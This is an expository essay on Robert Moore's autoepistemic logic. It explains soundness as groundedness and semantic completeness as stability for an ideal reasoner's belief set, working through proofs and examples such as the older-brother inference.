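# Soundness and completeness of an autoepistemic belief set as a form of self-trust

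## An agent that reasons about its own beliefs

Autoepistemic logic is a formal system for describing the beliefs of an agent that can reflect on what it believes. Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International, introduced it in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983), a technical note that became a journal article of the same title (1985). The logic came out of artificial intelligence, but it covers the more general subject of what a reasoner may conclude just from believing some things and not others.

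Moore wanted the beliefs of such an agent to be sound, meaning that they are true whenever the agent's starting assumptions are true. He also wanted them to be semantically complete, meaning that they include everything the agent could justify from its beliefs and from the knowledge that they are its beliefs. An agent that met both standards would seem to have good grounds for trusting itself, though this takes some work to check. The question is interesting partly because mathematical theories strong enough to express facts about their own proofs face strict limits on this kind of self-trust.

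### The older brother

Moore's example is his belief that he has no older brother. He reasoned that he would know if he had one, and that he knew of none, so he had none. He reached this conclusion without relying on a parent's testimony or piecing together evidence. His inference depends on a claim about how well informed he is and on the absence of any older brother from what he knows.

Moore imagines a different argument for a similar conclusion: most MIT graduates are eldest sons, I am an MIT graduate, so I am probably an eldest son. He calls this default reasoning, which means drawing a plausible conclusion from inconclusive evidence when there is no evidence against it. In the standard example, we assume that a bird named Tweety flies because birds usually fly, but we withdraw the assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

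Both kinds of reasoning are nonmonotonic, which means that a new axiom can remove theorems as well as add them, whereas in ordinary logic it can only add them. For example, Moore would have to withdraw his conclusion that he has no brother if he learned of one given up for adoption. Moore nevertheless distinguished the two kinds of reasoning, and he had a good argument. In the Tweety case, the premises that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can both be true even if Tweety can't fly. The argument about the brother is valid, because if Moore would have known of a brother, and knows of none, then he has none. If a brother did turn up, one of the premises would have been false, because Moore was not as well informed about his family as he supposed.

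Philosophers call an inference defeasible when its conclusion is only tentative, and Moore denied that purely autoepistemic reasoning is defeasible. He attributed its nonmonotonicity to the fact that the truth of "I do not believe P", like that of "I am hungry", depends on who says it and when. *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still lists his logic among systems of defeasible reasoning, which is fair as history but misleading about whether the reasoning is tentative.

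Moore said little about what goes wrong when one kind of statement stands in for the other. Three decades later, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński explained this in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*. The default "most A's are B's" and the substitute "any A is a B unless my information implies otherwise" do not imply each other. If 95 per cent of A's are B's but I don't know about one of the exceptions, the default is true and the substitute is false. If hardly any A's are B's but I have a full list of the A's that are not B's, the default is false and the substitute is true.

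The substitute can also miss conclusions that a sensible person would draw. If most Swedes are blond, most Japanese have black hair, and Boris is either Swedish or Japanese, it seems reasonable to expect that his hair is blond or black. But one rule applies only to people known to be Swedish and the other only to people known to be Japanese, so neither applies to Boris.

The autoepistemic statement is sometimes exactly the right one. Denecker and colleagues mention a customs database that records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American. Someone who finds no entry can conclude that the passenger is American, and the inference is as reliable as the record-keeping. The inference about the older brother works the same way, but relies on memory instead of a database.

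### Where the logic came from

*Non-Monotonic Logic I*, by McDermott and Doyle, appeared in a 1980 special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* on nonmonotonic reasoning. McDermott and Doyle wanted to model the beliefs of a system that has to make predictions from incomplete information and revise them later. They added to standard logic an operator M, where MP means "P is consistent", and a rule that, roughly, makes MP derivable if ¬P ("not P") is not derivable. The principle about birds can then be written with M in its condition: any bird can fly, provided that its being able to fly is consistent with the rest of the theory.

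McDermott glossed this formula as "most birds can fly". Moore read it to mean that the only birds unable to fly are those that one can infer to be unable to fly, which is a claim about the completeness of one's own information. So McDermott and Doyle had set out to formalise default reasoning but had built something better suited to autoepistemic reasoning.

McDermott and Doyle's 1980 logic allowed a theory to assert both that P is consistent and that P is false. McDermott tried to repair this in 1982 by adding the axioms of standard modal logics, which are logics of necessity and related notions. But with the axioms of S5, the system he found most plausible, the logic turned out to be no longer nonmonotonic. Moore explained the weakness of the 1980 version by treating its theories as the beliefs of an agent. Such an agent would know everything about what it did not believe, but might know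 nothing about what it did believe. He thought McDermott had misdiagnosed the problem because McDermott had in mind a logic of provability, when a logic of belief was needed. Israel's *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic* (1980) had already complained that work on nonmonotonic logic confused questions about proof with questions about knowledge.

Doyle had conjectured that the right foundation for nonmonotonic logic was G (now usually written GL), the modal logic that exactly describes provability in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. He withdrew the conjecture in a short unpublished note, *Non-Monotonic Logic and System G* (1981). He wrote that G describes what follows from one fixed set of axioms, whereas a nonmonotonic logic has to describe what follows from whatever axioms and assumptions are in force. He thanked Moore and Richard Stallman for the questions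 that had led him to see this.

Moore also drew on the work of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had been the respondent to McDermott at a conference in March 1980. Stalnaker wrote up his comments in a note that was not published until 1993, as *A Note on Non-monotonic Modal Logic*. It proposed closure conditions on the beliefs of an ideally rational agent, who should have no further conclusions left to draw. Moore adopted those conditions, coined the word "autoepistemic", and added an account, missing from the earlier systems, of when an agent's beliefs about its beliefs are true. McDermott's approach was more nearly right than Moore's criticism might suggest. As *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) recounts, Moore's logic turned out to coincide with a nonmonotonic modal logic of McDermott's general type, built on KD45, a standard logic of belief, instead of S5.

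### The language, and what makes a belief true

Moore kept to propositional logic because quantifiers that reach inside a belief operator raise further problems. The language starts with atoms, which are simple statements such as p and q with no internal structure, and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It adds one operator, L. The formula LP means "I believe P", where P can be any formula, including one that contains L. So LLp is a formula ("I believe that I believe p"), and so is L(Lp → p). A formula without any L, such as p ∨ ¬q, is objective, meaning that it concerns only the world outside the agent. McDermott and Doyle's MP becomes an abbreviation for ¬L¬P, so P counts as consistent for an agent when the agent does not believe ¬P.

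The belief set T, which Moore calls an "autoepistemic theory", contains all the formulas that the agent believes. The premises A are the agent's initial assumptions. If p stands for "I have an older brother", the premise in Moore's example is p → Lp, which means that if I have an older brother, I believe that I have one. The premises don't need to include Moore's report that he knows of no older brother, since that is a fact about T.

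Moore says what makes these formulas true in two stages.

Moore begins by ignoring the meaning of L. A propositional interpretation of T assigns true or false to every atom and to every formula of the form LP, treating LP as another atom. The usual truth tables determine the truth values of all other formulas. At this stage, an interpretation can make Lp true even if the agent has never entertained p. A propositional model of T is a propositional interpretation in which every formula of T is true. By the standard theorems of propositional logic, a formula is true in all the propositional models of T exactly when it follows from T by ordinary propositional reasoning.

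Then he restores the meaning of L. An autoepistemic interpretation of T is a propositional interpretation in which LP is true if and only if P is in T. T therefore fixes the truth value of every L-formula, so each assignment of truth values to the atoms gives exactly one autoepistemic interpretation. An autoepistemic model of T is an autoepistemic interpretation in which every formula of T is true.

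Intuitively, the definitions describe an agent in a particular world. The world determines which atoms are true, and the agent's beliefs determine which L-formulas are true. Together they determine one autoepistemic interpretation, which is a model of T if and only if everything the agent believes is true.

A language with the single atom p is enough to illustrate the definitions. Let T₀ contain only the conditional p → Lp, and let T₁ contain both p and that conditional. Each belief set has two autoepistemic interpretations, one for a world where the agent has an older brother (p is true) and one for a world where it does not (p is false).

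| Belief set | p | Lp | p → Lp | Autoepistemic model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ = {p → Lp} | true | false | false | no |
| T₀ = {p → Lp} | false | false | true | yes |
| T₁ = {p → Lp, p} | true | true | true | yes |
| T₁ = {p → Lp, p} | false | true | true | no, because p is in T₁ and false |

Consider T₀. If we stop at the propositional stage, there are four ways to assign truth values to p and Lp, and the conditional excludes only one of them, where p is true and Lp false. In one of the three that remain, p and Lp are both true. So "I have no older brother" does not follow from the premise by propositional logic. At the autoepistemic stage Lp has to be false, since p is not in T₀. Two assignments are left, the conditional excludes the one with a brother in it, and ¬p is true in the only model that survives. This is Moore's inference about his brother, reconstructed. The extra information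 came from what T₀ does not contain. (T₀ does not contain ¬p either. An ideal reasoner would notice the inference and add it.)

With T₁ the agent believes it has a brother, so Lp is true whatever the world is like, and the conditional holds automatically. In the last row, the agent believes it has a brother but has none. The definitions allow this because they require an interpretation to be right about what the agent believes, without requiring those beliefs to be true. As Moore puts it, in a logic of belief there is no reason to expect a connection between the truth of LP and the truth of P.

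Denecker and colleagues find a second reading of L in Moore's paper, besides belief, on which LP means that P is a theorem of the theory in which the formula occurs. They consider this reading more precise and argue that Moore's definitions do not capture it. They may be right, but the truth of LP in an autoepistemic interpretation depends only on whether P is in T, and the definition does not require the agent to have derived P. The difference between believing and proving will be important in the later comparison with arithmetic.

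### An ideal reasoner, though not an infallible one

No human or machine has the kind of belief set Moore has in mind. An agent that believes p and draws every consequence will also believe p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, and so on without end. If it also reflects on its beliefs, it will believe Lp, LLp and LLLp. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, reviews the standard objection, called logical omniscience, that in these logics an agent believes every tautology and every consequence of its beliefs, while people have limited resources and miss most of them.

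Moore calls his account a competence model. It assumes unbounded time and memory, and he concedes that it is "not a plausible model of any finite agent". It describes the state toward which rational agents should converge as their resources grow. He also considers a more limited reasoner, for which L means "I can infer this in at most n steps". Inferring P may take exactly n steps and inferring P ∨ Q one more, so the agent would believe P but not P ∨ Q. McDermott and Doyle's 1980 logic allows for such agents, and Moore counts this against it.

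The idealisation is useful for studying self-trust, even though real agents may not converge on such a tidy set of beliefs. If even this idealised agent cannot vouch for its own beliefs, the reason will not be a lack of time or memory.

Moore's agent is ideal only in its reasoning and in its access to its own beliefs. It has no special access to the world, so its premises may be false, and it may believe it has a brother who does not exist. Its language can express the link between belief and truth with the formula Lp → p, which means "if I believe that I have an older brother, then I have one." In both rows for T₀ this formula is true because Lp is false. In the rows for T₁ it is true if the brother exists and false if he does not. The meaning of L therefore does not guarantee the formula, and an agent that accepted it for each of its beliefs would be claiming that all of them are true.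 Can an ideally rational agent make this claim, and would it be right to?

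## Soundness as truth of the beliefs given the premises

Moore required that an agent's beliefs be guaranteed true if its premises are true. He could not require that all of the beliefs be true, because an agent can reason perfectly and still start from false premises. Formally, a belief set T is sound with respect to premises A when every autoepistemic interpretation of T that makes all of A true also makes all of T true. This means that in any world where the agent believes exactly T and the premises are true, the rest of its beliefs are true as well.

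In the older brother example, suppose the premise is p → Lp and an agent believes only this premise and ¬p. In a world where the agent has an older brother, Lp is false because p is not among its beliefs. The premise is then false, so that world doesn't count. In a world where the agent has no older brother, the premise and ¬p are both true. Both beliefs are true in the only world that counts, so the belief set is sound.

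A second agent has the belief set T₁ from the earlier table, which contains the premise and p. The premise is true in both worlds, but p is false in the world where the agent has no brother. T₁ is therefore unsound, even if the agent does have a brother.

### The weakest condition that gives the guarantee

Moore claimed that his definition is the weakest condition that guarantees true beliefs whenever the premises are true. His argument starts from the one autoepistemic interpretation of T, which he calls I, that is determined by the actual world and the agent's actual beliefs.

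Suppose first that T is sound. If the premises are true in I, then the definition of soundness covers I, so all of T is true in I. Soundness is therefore enough for the guarantee.

Suppose that T is not sound. Then some interpretation J makes all the premises true and at least one belief false. I and J are both interpretations of the same belief set, so they agree on every formula of the form LP and can differ only on the atoms, which describe the outside world. Even an agent that knows its own beliefs perfectly can't tell from them which assignment to the atoms is the real one. So J might be I, in which case the agent has true premises and a false belief. A condition that allows such a T therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true whenever its premises are.

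Soundness requires the truth of the premises to guarantee the truth of the beliefs. This is stronger than requiring that, in I itself, either some premise is false or all the beliefs are true. A lucky guess meets the weaker condition, and nobody could check it without knowing a good deal about the actual world. Whether T is sound depends only on A and T.

Soundness also requires the premises A to include anything that the agent takes for granted about the world. Moore allows the atoms to take any combination of truth values, including combinations that their meanings exclude. If p stands for "Smith is a bachelor" and q for "Smith is unmarried", some interpretations make p true and q false. An agent that has the premise p and believes q is therefore unsound unless p → q is also a premise.

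### What the agent assumes and what is true by construction

The definition holds fixed the truth of the premises, which is an assumption and may be wrong, and the facts about what T contains, which are true by definition in every autoepistemic interpretation of T. Moore's 1984 paper, *Possible-World Semantics for Autoepistemic Logic*, includes both in its informal account of soundness, which requires the beliefs to be true given the premises and "given that T is, in fact, the set of beliefs under consideration".

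Kurt Konolige made the same distinction in *Ideal Introspective Belief* (1992). An agent's belief that q is a judgment about the real world and may be wrong. Its belief that Lq is about its own belief set, so the truth of Lq depends only on that set.

The first agent's conclusion depends on this second fixed point. If interpretations could give Lp any truth value, we would have to consider a world in which the brother exists and Lp is true. The premise would hold there and ¬p would be false, so the belief set would fail the test. The agent is safe in believing ¬p only because it does not believe p, and this fact about the agent stays the same however the outside world varies.

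Moore proved a further theorem that makes the difference in status precise. If a formula is true in every autoepistemic interpretation of T, adding it to the premises never changes whether T is sound, because the same interpretations make the premises true before and after the addition. So an agent gains nothing by listing "I believe this" and "I do not believe that" among its premises. Adding a claim about the world, however, can change whether T is sound. The second agent above becomes sound if we add p to its premises, though it then takes the brother for granted.

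Premises can contain L, so they can imply that I believe something without implying that it is true. Suppose my premises are "it is Tuesday" and "if it is Tuesday, I believe that the library is open", and I add the belief that the library is open. The second premise is then true, but the library may still be shut. Because my premises can all be true while this belief is false, my belief set is unsound.

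McDermott and Doyle noticed that premises of this form have no consistent fixed point (their counterpart of an acceptable belief set) in their 1980 logic, and they considered this a problem. Moore disagreed and thought the logic gave the right result. I think most readers who work through the library example will agree with him.

### Groundedness, and the proof that it is the same thing

Checking soundness from the definition means going through the ways the world might be. Moore also gave a condition for soundness, called groundedness, that uses only derivations. Let B(T) be the facts about T's contents, namely LP for every P in T and ¬LP for every P not in T. Then T is grounded in A if and only if every formula of T follows by ordinary propositional logic from A together with B(T).

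The first agent's belief ¬p passes this test in one step. Since p is not in T, the formula ¬Lp is in B(T), and ¬p follows from ¬Lp and the premise p → Lp.

Konolige gives an example of an unsound belief set. The only premise is p ∨ q, but the agent also believes p, and therefore Lp, L(p ∨ q) and so on. Such a set can be stable, that is, closed under propositional logic and containing all the truths about its own contents. But p does not follow from p ∨ q and B(T). B(T) includes Lp, but propositional logic treats Lp as an atom unrelated to p. The set is also unsound under the semantic definition, because the premise is true in a world where q is true and p is false, but the agent's belief in p is false there.

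Moore proves in Theorem 4 that *T* is sound with respect to *A* if and only if *T* is grounded in *A*. The proof has three steps.

1. A propositional interpretation makes every formula of B(T) true exactly when it makes LP true for each P in T and false for each P not in T. This is the definition of an autoepistemic interpretation of T. So the autoepistemic interpretations of T that make A true are exactly the propositional models of A ∪ B(T).
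2. By definition, T is sound with respect to A if and only if every formula of T is true in all of those interpretations. By the first step, this holds if and only if every formula of T is true in all the propositional models of A ∪ B(T).
3. A formula is true in all the propositional models of a set exactly when it follows from that set by propositional reasoning. So T is sound with respect to A if and only if every formula of T follows from A ∪ B(T), which is what groundedness means.

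Moore proved the two directions separately, which takes longer but makes it clearer what each one needs. Deriving soundness from groundedness requires only that propositional reasoning preserve truth. The converse requires the completeness theorem for propositional logic, by which every formula true in all models of a set can be derived from that set. The lecture slides of TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) take a shortcut by defining soundness as groundedness and recording the first step of the proof as an observation.

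The theorem does not require an ideal agent. T may contain only two formulas, contradict itself, or include a conjunction without its conjuncts. Moore wanted his semantics to also cover logically deficient agents, so we can ask whether such an agent's beliefs are sound.

His 1984 paper includes a case in which one extra belief removes the support for another. The premises are ¬Lp → q ("if I do not believe p, then q is true") and ¬Lq → p. If an agent believes these premises and p, but not q, then ¬Lq is in B(T), and p follows from the second premise. The belief set is grounded, and so it is sound.

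If the agent also believes q, then Lp and Lq are both true, and neither premise's "if" clause is satisfied. Both premises are then true whatever the values of p and q, so they support neither belief. In three of the four possible assignments to p and q, the agent has at least one false belief. The agent was sound in believing p only as long as it did not believe q.

We can use groundedness to test a finished belief set but not to build one. The formulas in B(T) depend on everything that T contains and everything it leaves out, so we can't write them down until T is settled. Moore pointed out that an inference from the absence of a belief is unreliable at any intermediate stage of building T, because a later inference may supply the missing belief.

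Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987) uses an equation from Moore that has the same circularity. In the notation used here, the equation is T = Cn(A ∪ B(T)), where Cn means "all the propositional consequences of", so T appears on both sides. Groundedness is half of the equation, namely that everything in T is also in Cn(A ∪ B(T)).

Konolige calls this kind of groundedness "fairly weak", because a derivation may use the positive facts in B(T) as well as the negative ones. An agent with the premise Lp → p can then support its belief in p by the fact that it believes p. This support is circular, but the guarantee still holds, because if the premise is true and the agent believes p, then p is true.

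### False premises, missing premises and premises that cannot be true

Suppose the premises A and the beliefs T both contain only p, and p is false. T is sound with respect to A because its one belief is true whenever the premise is, yet that belief is false. An ideal agent would also have some true beliefs, namely tautologies and truths about its own beliefs, but its beliefs about the outside world could still be badly wrong.

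Soundness does help locate errors, because if a sound belief set contains a falsehood, at least one premise is false. Denecker and colleagues work through an inference that a particular A is a B, which relies on three claims: that any A is a B unless the theory contains evidence to the contrary, that this thing is an A, and that the theory contains no such evidence. If the conclusion is false, they blame the first claim. In Moore's terms, the third claim belongs to B(T) rather than to the premises and can't be false, so the error must be in one of the other two.

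A belief set can also be sound without containing the premises. The empty set is sound with respect to any A, because it contains nothing that could be false. If A contains only p, a belief set T containing only ¬Lp is sound too, since p is not in T and the agent is right that it does not believe p. The definition of soundness uses A only to evaluate T and doesn't require the agent to accept the formulas in A. Moore therefore needed a separate requirement that T contain A. He called a belief set that an ideal agent might hold on the basis of A a stable expansion of A. It has to contain A, be stable, and be sound with respect to A.

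This also helps explain how the logic can be nonmonotonic. If we keep T fixed and add premises, a sound T stays sound, because adding premises can only reduce the set of interpretations that make them all true. For example, if we add p to the premises of the first agent, who believes p → Lp and ¬p, its belief set is still sound because no interpretation of it makes both premises true. But if the agent then adds p to its beliefs, Lp becomes true, and both premises are true in the world with a brother, where ¬p is false. The agent has to give up ¬p because its beliefs have changed, and L now refers to the new ones.

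The third case is the most worrying for deriving self-trust from soundness. Let the only premise be ¬Lp, "I do not believe p", and let T be the set of all formulas, so that the agent believes everything, including both p and ¬p. Since every formula P is in T, LP is true in every autoepistemic interpretation of T. The premise ¬Lp is therefore false in all of them, and T is vacuously sound. Groundedness gives the same result, because ¬Lp contradicts the formula Lp in B(T), and everything follows from a contradiction.

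The premise is sensible, so the fault lies elsewhere. An agent that believes ¬Lp and does not believe p is also sound, and its premise is true. But soundness alone gives no reason to prefer this agent to the one that believes everything.

If a belief set T is sound and some autoepistemic interpretation of T makes the premises true, that interpretation is a model of T, so T is consistent. An inconsistent belief set can therefore be sound only if the premises contradict the facts about what it contains. Consistent premises without L never contradict these facts, because some assignment to the atoms makes them true whatever the agent believes. For such premises, every sound belief set is consistent.

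For premises that do contain L, there is a simple test. Creignou, Meier and colleagues (2010) proved in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* that the set of all formulas is a stable expansion of A exactly when adding every subformula of A that begins with L makes A inconsistent. The set of all formulas contains A and is always stable, so the same test shows whether it is sound with respect to A. If A is ¬Lp, adding Lp gives a contradiction, so the set is sound. Adding Lp to p → Lp gives no contradiction, so the agent that believes everything is unsound with respect to the premise about the brother.

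The TU Dresden slides contain a less obvious example, with the premises Lp → p and ¬L¬Lp. The second premise means "I do not believe that I do not believe p". These premises have a consistent stable expansion that contains p, but the set of all formulas is also a stable expansion.

### Other things that "sound" can mean

Philosophers usually call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Moore's soundness is closer to what they call validity, with the facts about the agent's beliefs counted among the premises. Readers who assume the philosophical usage will wrongly think that Moore's soundness also requires the premises to be true.

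Neither soundness nor consistency implies the other. The set of all formulas is inconsistent but sound with respect to the premise ¬Lp. An agent that believes p on no premises may be consistent, but it is unsound, because p could be false.

If p is true, that same agent has only true beliefs, so soundness also differs from plain truth. Plain truth concerns only the interpretation I, while soundness concerns every interpretation that makes the premises true, which may not include I.

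In logic textbooks, soundness is usually a property of a proof system. A system is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and a single proof of soundness covers every possible derivation. Moore defines soundness for a set of beliefs and does not mention rules, so two agents with the same premises and equally good rules could differ in soundness because one made an unlucky guess. He also calls autoepistemic logic as a whole "sound and complete", which is closer to the textbook sense. Theorem 4 is the soundness half of that claim, since it matches a condition on derivations with a condition on truth.

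Logicians call a theory of arithmetic sound in yet another sense if all its theorems, including its axioms, are true in the intended interpretation, the whole numbers. This is much closer to plain truth than to Moore's soundness. Under the analogue of Moore's standard, with the axioms as premises, Peano arithmetic would be sound simply because its rules of inference preserve truth, and a theory with a false axiom about the numbers would be sound for the same reason.

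## Semantic completeness as believing everything one's beliefs justify

The empty belief set is sound whatever the premises are, so an ideal reasoner needs more than soundness. Moore also requires semantic completeness, which means that a belief set T contains every formula that is true in all the autoepistemic models of T, that is, in every world where the agent believes exactly T and all those beliefs are true.

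Moore argues for the requirement by cases. If P is true in every autoepistemic model of T, then P must be true whenever the agent's beliefs are true, and an ideally rational agent should be able to recognise this and infer P. If P is false in some model, then for all the agent can tell, the world is as that model describes, so the agent is justified in not believing P.

The earlier belief set T₀, which contains only p → Lp, is not semantically complete, because it lacks ¬p, which is true in its only model. Adding ¬p does not make it complete. Once the agent believes ¬p, L¬p is true in every model and the agent must believe it too, then LL¬p, and so on without end.

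The agent also cannot simply add everything that is currently true in all its models. Before it believes L¬p, the formula ¬LL¬p ("I do not believe that I believe ¬p") is true. If it adds both L¬p and ¬LL¬p, the second formula becomes false, and the agent is mistaken about itself.

Semantic completeness can require an agent to add beliefs, but never to drop any. A model of T makes all of T true by definition, so T cannot contain a formula that is false in one of its models. The second half of Moore's argument therefore does not limit what the agent may believe, although it sounds as if it does. The definition of semantic completeness also does not mention premises.

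### Stalnaker's conditions

Checking every model is impractical, so Moore looked for conditions on T itself. He took over three from Stalnaker, and he calls a belief set stable if it meets all of them:

1. If P₁, …, Pₙ are in T and Q follows from them by propositional logic, then Q is in T.
2. Whenever T contains P, it also contains LP.
3. Whenever T lacks P, it contains ¬LP.

If T is also consistent, two more conditions follow:

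4. T contains LP only if it also contains P.
5. T contains ¬LP only if it lacks P.

For condition 4, suppose that LP is in T but P is not. By condition 3, ¬LP is in T too, which makes T inconsistent. For condition 5, suppose that ¬LP and P are both in T. By condition 2, LP is in T, so T is again inconsistent.

The set of all formulas is stable but inconsistent. Because it contains every P, it satisfies condition 4 but violates condition 5.

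### Why stability and semantic completeness coincide

Moore's Theorem 3 states that a belief set is semantically complete if and only if it is stable.

Suppose first that T is semantically complete. Each of Stalnaker's conditions requires T to contain some formula, so it is enough to show that this formula is true in every autoepistemic model of T.

- For condition 1, every model of T makes P₁, …, Pₙ true, so it makes their consequence Q true.
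- For condition 2, if P is in T, then LP is true in every autoepistemic interpretation of T, and so in every model.
- For condition 3, if P is not in T, then ¬LP is true in every autoepistemic interpretation for the same reason.

Now suppose that T is stable. Moore proves this direction by rewriting formulas in a normal form and using his Theorem 1, but a remark earlier in his paper leads to a shorter proof.

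1. Take any propositional model of T. For each P in T, condition 2 puts LP in T, so the model makes LP true. For each P not in T, condition 3 puts ¬LP in T, so the model makes LP false. It is therefore an autoepistemic model.
2. Let P be true in every autoepistemic model of T. By the first step, P is true in every propositional model of T.
3. By the completeness theorem for propositional logic, P follows from T by propositional reasoning. By condition 1, P is in T.

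The proof also covers belief sets with no autoepistemic models. Every formula is vacuously true in all models of such a set, so the set is semantically complete only if it contains every formula. For example, if an agent's only belief is Lp, its belief set has no autoepistemic models, because the agent does not believe p and Lp is therefore false in every world.

### Being exactly right about oneself

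For a consistent stable set, conditions 2 and 4 together mean that LP is in T exactly when P is in T. Conditions 3 and 5 together mean that ¬LP is in T exactly when P is not. Since LP is true exactly when P is in T, the agent believes every true sentence of the form LP or ¬LP and no false ones.

This accuracy extends to every formula whose atoms all lie inside an L, such as Lp ∨ ¬LLq. The truth of such a formula depends only on the truth of its L-parts, and T settles each of these correctly, so by condition 1 it settles the whole formula correctly. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* describes such agents as having "no meta-ignorance".

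Consistency matters because an agent that believes everything will believe ¬LP for every P, and each of those beliefs is false. Its beliefs of the form LP are all true, since it does believe P.

Real people fall well short of this. Israel, in *A Weak Logic of Knowledge and Belief* (1985), rejected conditions 2 and 3 as general principles about belief. He appealed to Freud and pointed out that we often work out what we must have believed from what we did. For example, a man who says he thinks the ice will hold, but walks around the lake, may infer from his route that he didn't believe it would.

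I think Israel is right about people, but his objection barely weakens Moore's model of an ideal reasoner. It does show that the agent's self-knowledge is a requirement of the model rather than a discovery about minds. Moore allows belief sets that are wrong about themselves, and requiring stability excludes them.

### True objective beliefs make all the beliefs true

Many beliefs are about both the world and the agent's own beliefs. For example, p → Lp links the brother's existence to the agent's belief that he exists. By Moore's Theorem 1, if T is stable, any autoepistemic interpretation of T that makes its objective formulas true makes all of T true. An agent with stable beliefs that is right about the world and about itself therefore cannot have a false belief of this mixed kind.

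To see how the proof works, suppose that a consistent stable set T contains p → Lp, which is equivalent to ¬p ∨ Lp. If the agent believes p, then Lp is true, and so is the formula. If the agent does not believe p, then T contains ¬Lp, and the agent infers ¬p from ¬Lp and ¬p ∨ Lp. Since ¬p is objective and we assume that all the agent's objective beliefs are true, ¬p is true, and so is the formula.

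The general proof uses the same argument. In propositional logic, any formula is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses, each a disjunction of one objective formula G and some formulas of the form LH or ¬LH. If T contains a clause and one of its L-parts, that part is true because the agent is right about its own beliefs, so the clause is true. Otherwise T contains the negations of all the clause's L-parts. G then follows, so G is in T and is true by assumption, which makes the clause true.

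So if a consistent stable agent has any false belief, at least one of its objective beliefs is false. The agent could limit its search for errors to its beliefs about the outside world.

### The objective beliefs determine the others

Theorem 2 states that if two stable sets contain the same objective formulas, they contain exactly the same formulas. Moore proves this by induction on how deeply the L's are nested. Suppose the two sets contain the same formulas up to some depth, and the first set contains a clause one level deeper. If the first set contains one of the clause's L-parts, say LH, then it also contains H. Since H is less deeply nested, the second set contains H and therefore LH. The same argument works for a part of the form ¬LH, except that H is missing from both sets. If the first set contains none of the L-parts, it contains the objective part G, and so does the second set.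 In each case the second set contains the whole clause.

As a result, an ideal reasoner who accepts p → Lp always takes a position on p. Suppose he has no opinion on whether he has an older brother. Then he can't believe that he would know if he had one, because he would notice that he doesn't believe he has one and conclude that he doesn't. An ordinary person can easily hold the general principle and forget to apply it.

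Moore proved that the objective beliefs determine the rest but did not show how to construct the rest from them. *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic* (Marek, 1986) gives a construction. It starts with a consistent set of objective formulas that contains all its own objective consequences. For every objective formula F, it adds LF if F is in the set and ¬LF if F is not, and then adds the propositional consequences in which L's are nested at most one deep. It repeats this process for the formulas of depth one, then depth two, and so on. The union of all the stages is a stable set.

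This works because each stage settles all the formulas of a given depth before the agent forms any beliefs about whether it believes them. The agent therefore can't repeat the brotherless agent's mistake of adding L¬p together with ¬LL¬p.

Marek proved that each such objective starting set determines exactly one stable set. He also gave a procedure for testing whether a formula is in that stable set, which breaks the formula into clauses and then tests the less deeply nested formulas inside the L's. If a computer can decide whether the agent believes any given objective formula, it can do the same for every formula.

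Marek's paper also claims that no stable set properly includes another, a result first proved by Halpern and Moses. The claim must be restricted to consistent sets, since the set of all formulas is stable and includes every other stable set. If one consistent stable set properly included another, then by Theorem 2 the larger would contain an objective formula F that the smaller lacks. The smaller set would contain ¬LF, so the larger would contain both LF and ¬LF and be inconsistent. An ideal reasoner therefore cannot learn a new fact about the world without giving up at least one belief, namely that it does not believe that fact.

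Theorem 2 depends on the language being propositional. In first-order autoepistemic logic, which adds quantifiers such as "for every x", two different stable expansions can contain the same objective formulas, as *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination* (2008) notes. Marek recovered a version of the theorem for a restricted logic with quantifiers, but only under conditions he called very strong. One is that an agent believes something has a property only if it can name a thing it believes has that property. A householder who finds a smashed window and believes somebody broke in, but suspects nobody in particular, would violate this condition.

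### Complete beliefs that the premises do not support

Konolige's example of an agent that has the premise p ∨ q but also believes p, used earlier to illustrate unsoundness, also shows that semantic completeness has little to do with premises. The stable set built from p and its objective consequences is semantically complete by Theorem 3. The agent has inferred everything it should from its belief in p, even though its premise does not justify that belief.

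The example is easier to picture in terms of possible worlds. Suppose an agent considers certain worlds possible and believes exactly what is true in all of them, where LP is true in a world when P is true in every world the agent considers possible. The belief sets that arise this way are exactly the stable ones, a result from Moore's 1984 paper that Halpern and Moses, and also Melvin Fitting, found independently. If the language has finitely many atoms, the agent's beliefs are all true if and only if the actual world is among those it considers possible.

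Konolige's agent considers two worlds possible, one where p and q are both true and one where only p is true. Its beliefs were unsound in the world where only q is true, which is not one of these two. Even in that world, the agent is right that it believes p and does not believe q.

Suppose the only premise is p ∨ q and the only atoms are p and q. Three worlds make the premise true, and an agent could consider any nonempty selection of them possible, so seven consistent stable sets contain the premise. All seven are semantically complete. Marek showed that a stable set is sound with respect to objective premises exactly when its objective beliefs all follow from those premises. Of the seven, only the set in which the agent considers all three worlds possible is sound. In the other six, the agent rules out at least one world for no reason. Moore explains that the stability conditions don't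 specify what an agent should not believe, so he needed groundedness as well.

### Other things that "complete" can mean

Logicians often call a theory complete if it contains either P or ¬P for every formula P, but a semantically complete belief set need not do this. An agent that believes only what logic and introspection require has no opinion about p, so its belief set contains neither p nor ¬p. It does believe ¬Lp and ¬L¬p, because it knows that it has no opinion. A stable set contains either LP or ¬LP for every formula P, but it contains every atom or its negation only if the agent considers at most one world possible. Konolige's phrase "introspectively complete" describes what stability guarantees better.

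A completeness theorem for a logic states that a system of rules can derive every formula that is true in all the relevant models. The theorem for propositional logic, used in the proof above, is the standard example, and Solovay's theorem about the provability logic GL is another. Semantic completeness, by contrast, is a property of one agent's beliefs and doesn't refer to rules. When Moore calls autoepistemic logic complete, he relies on Theorem 3, which matches the semantic requirement with Stalnaker's conditions.

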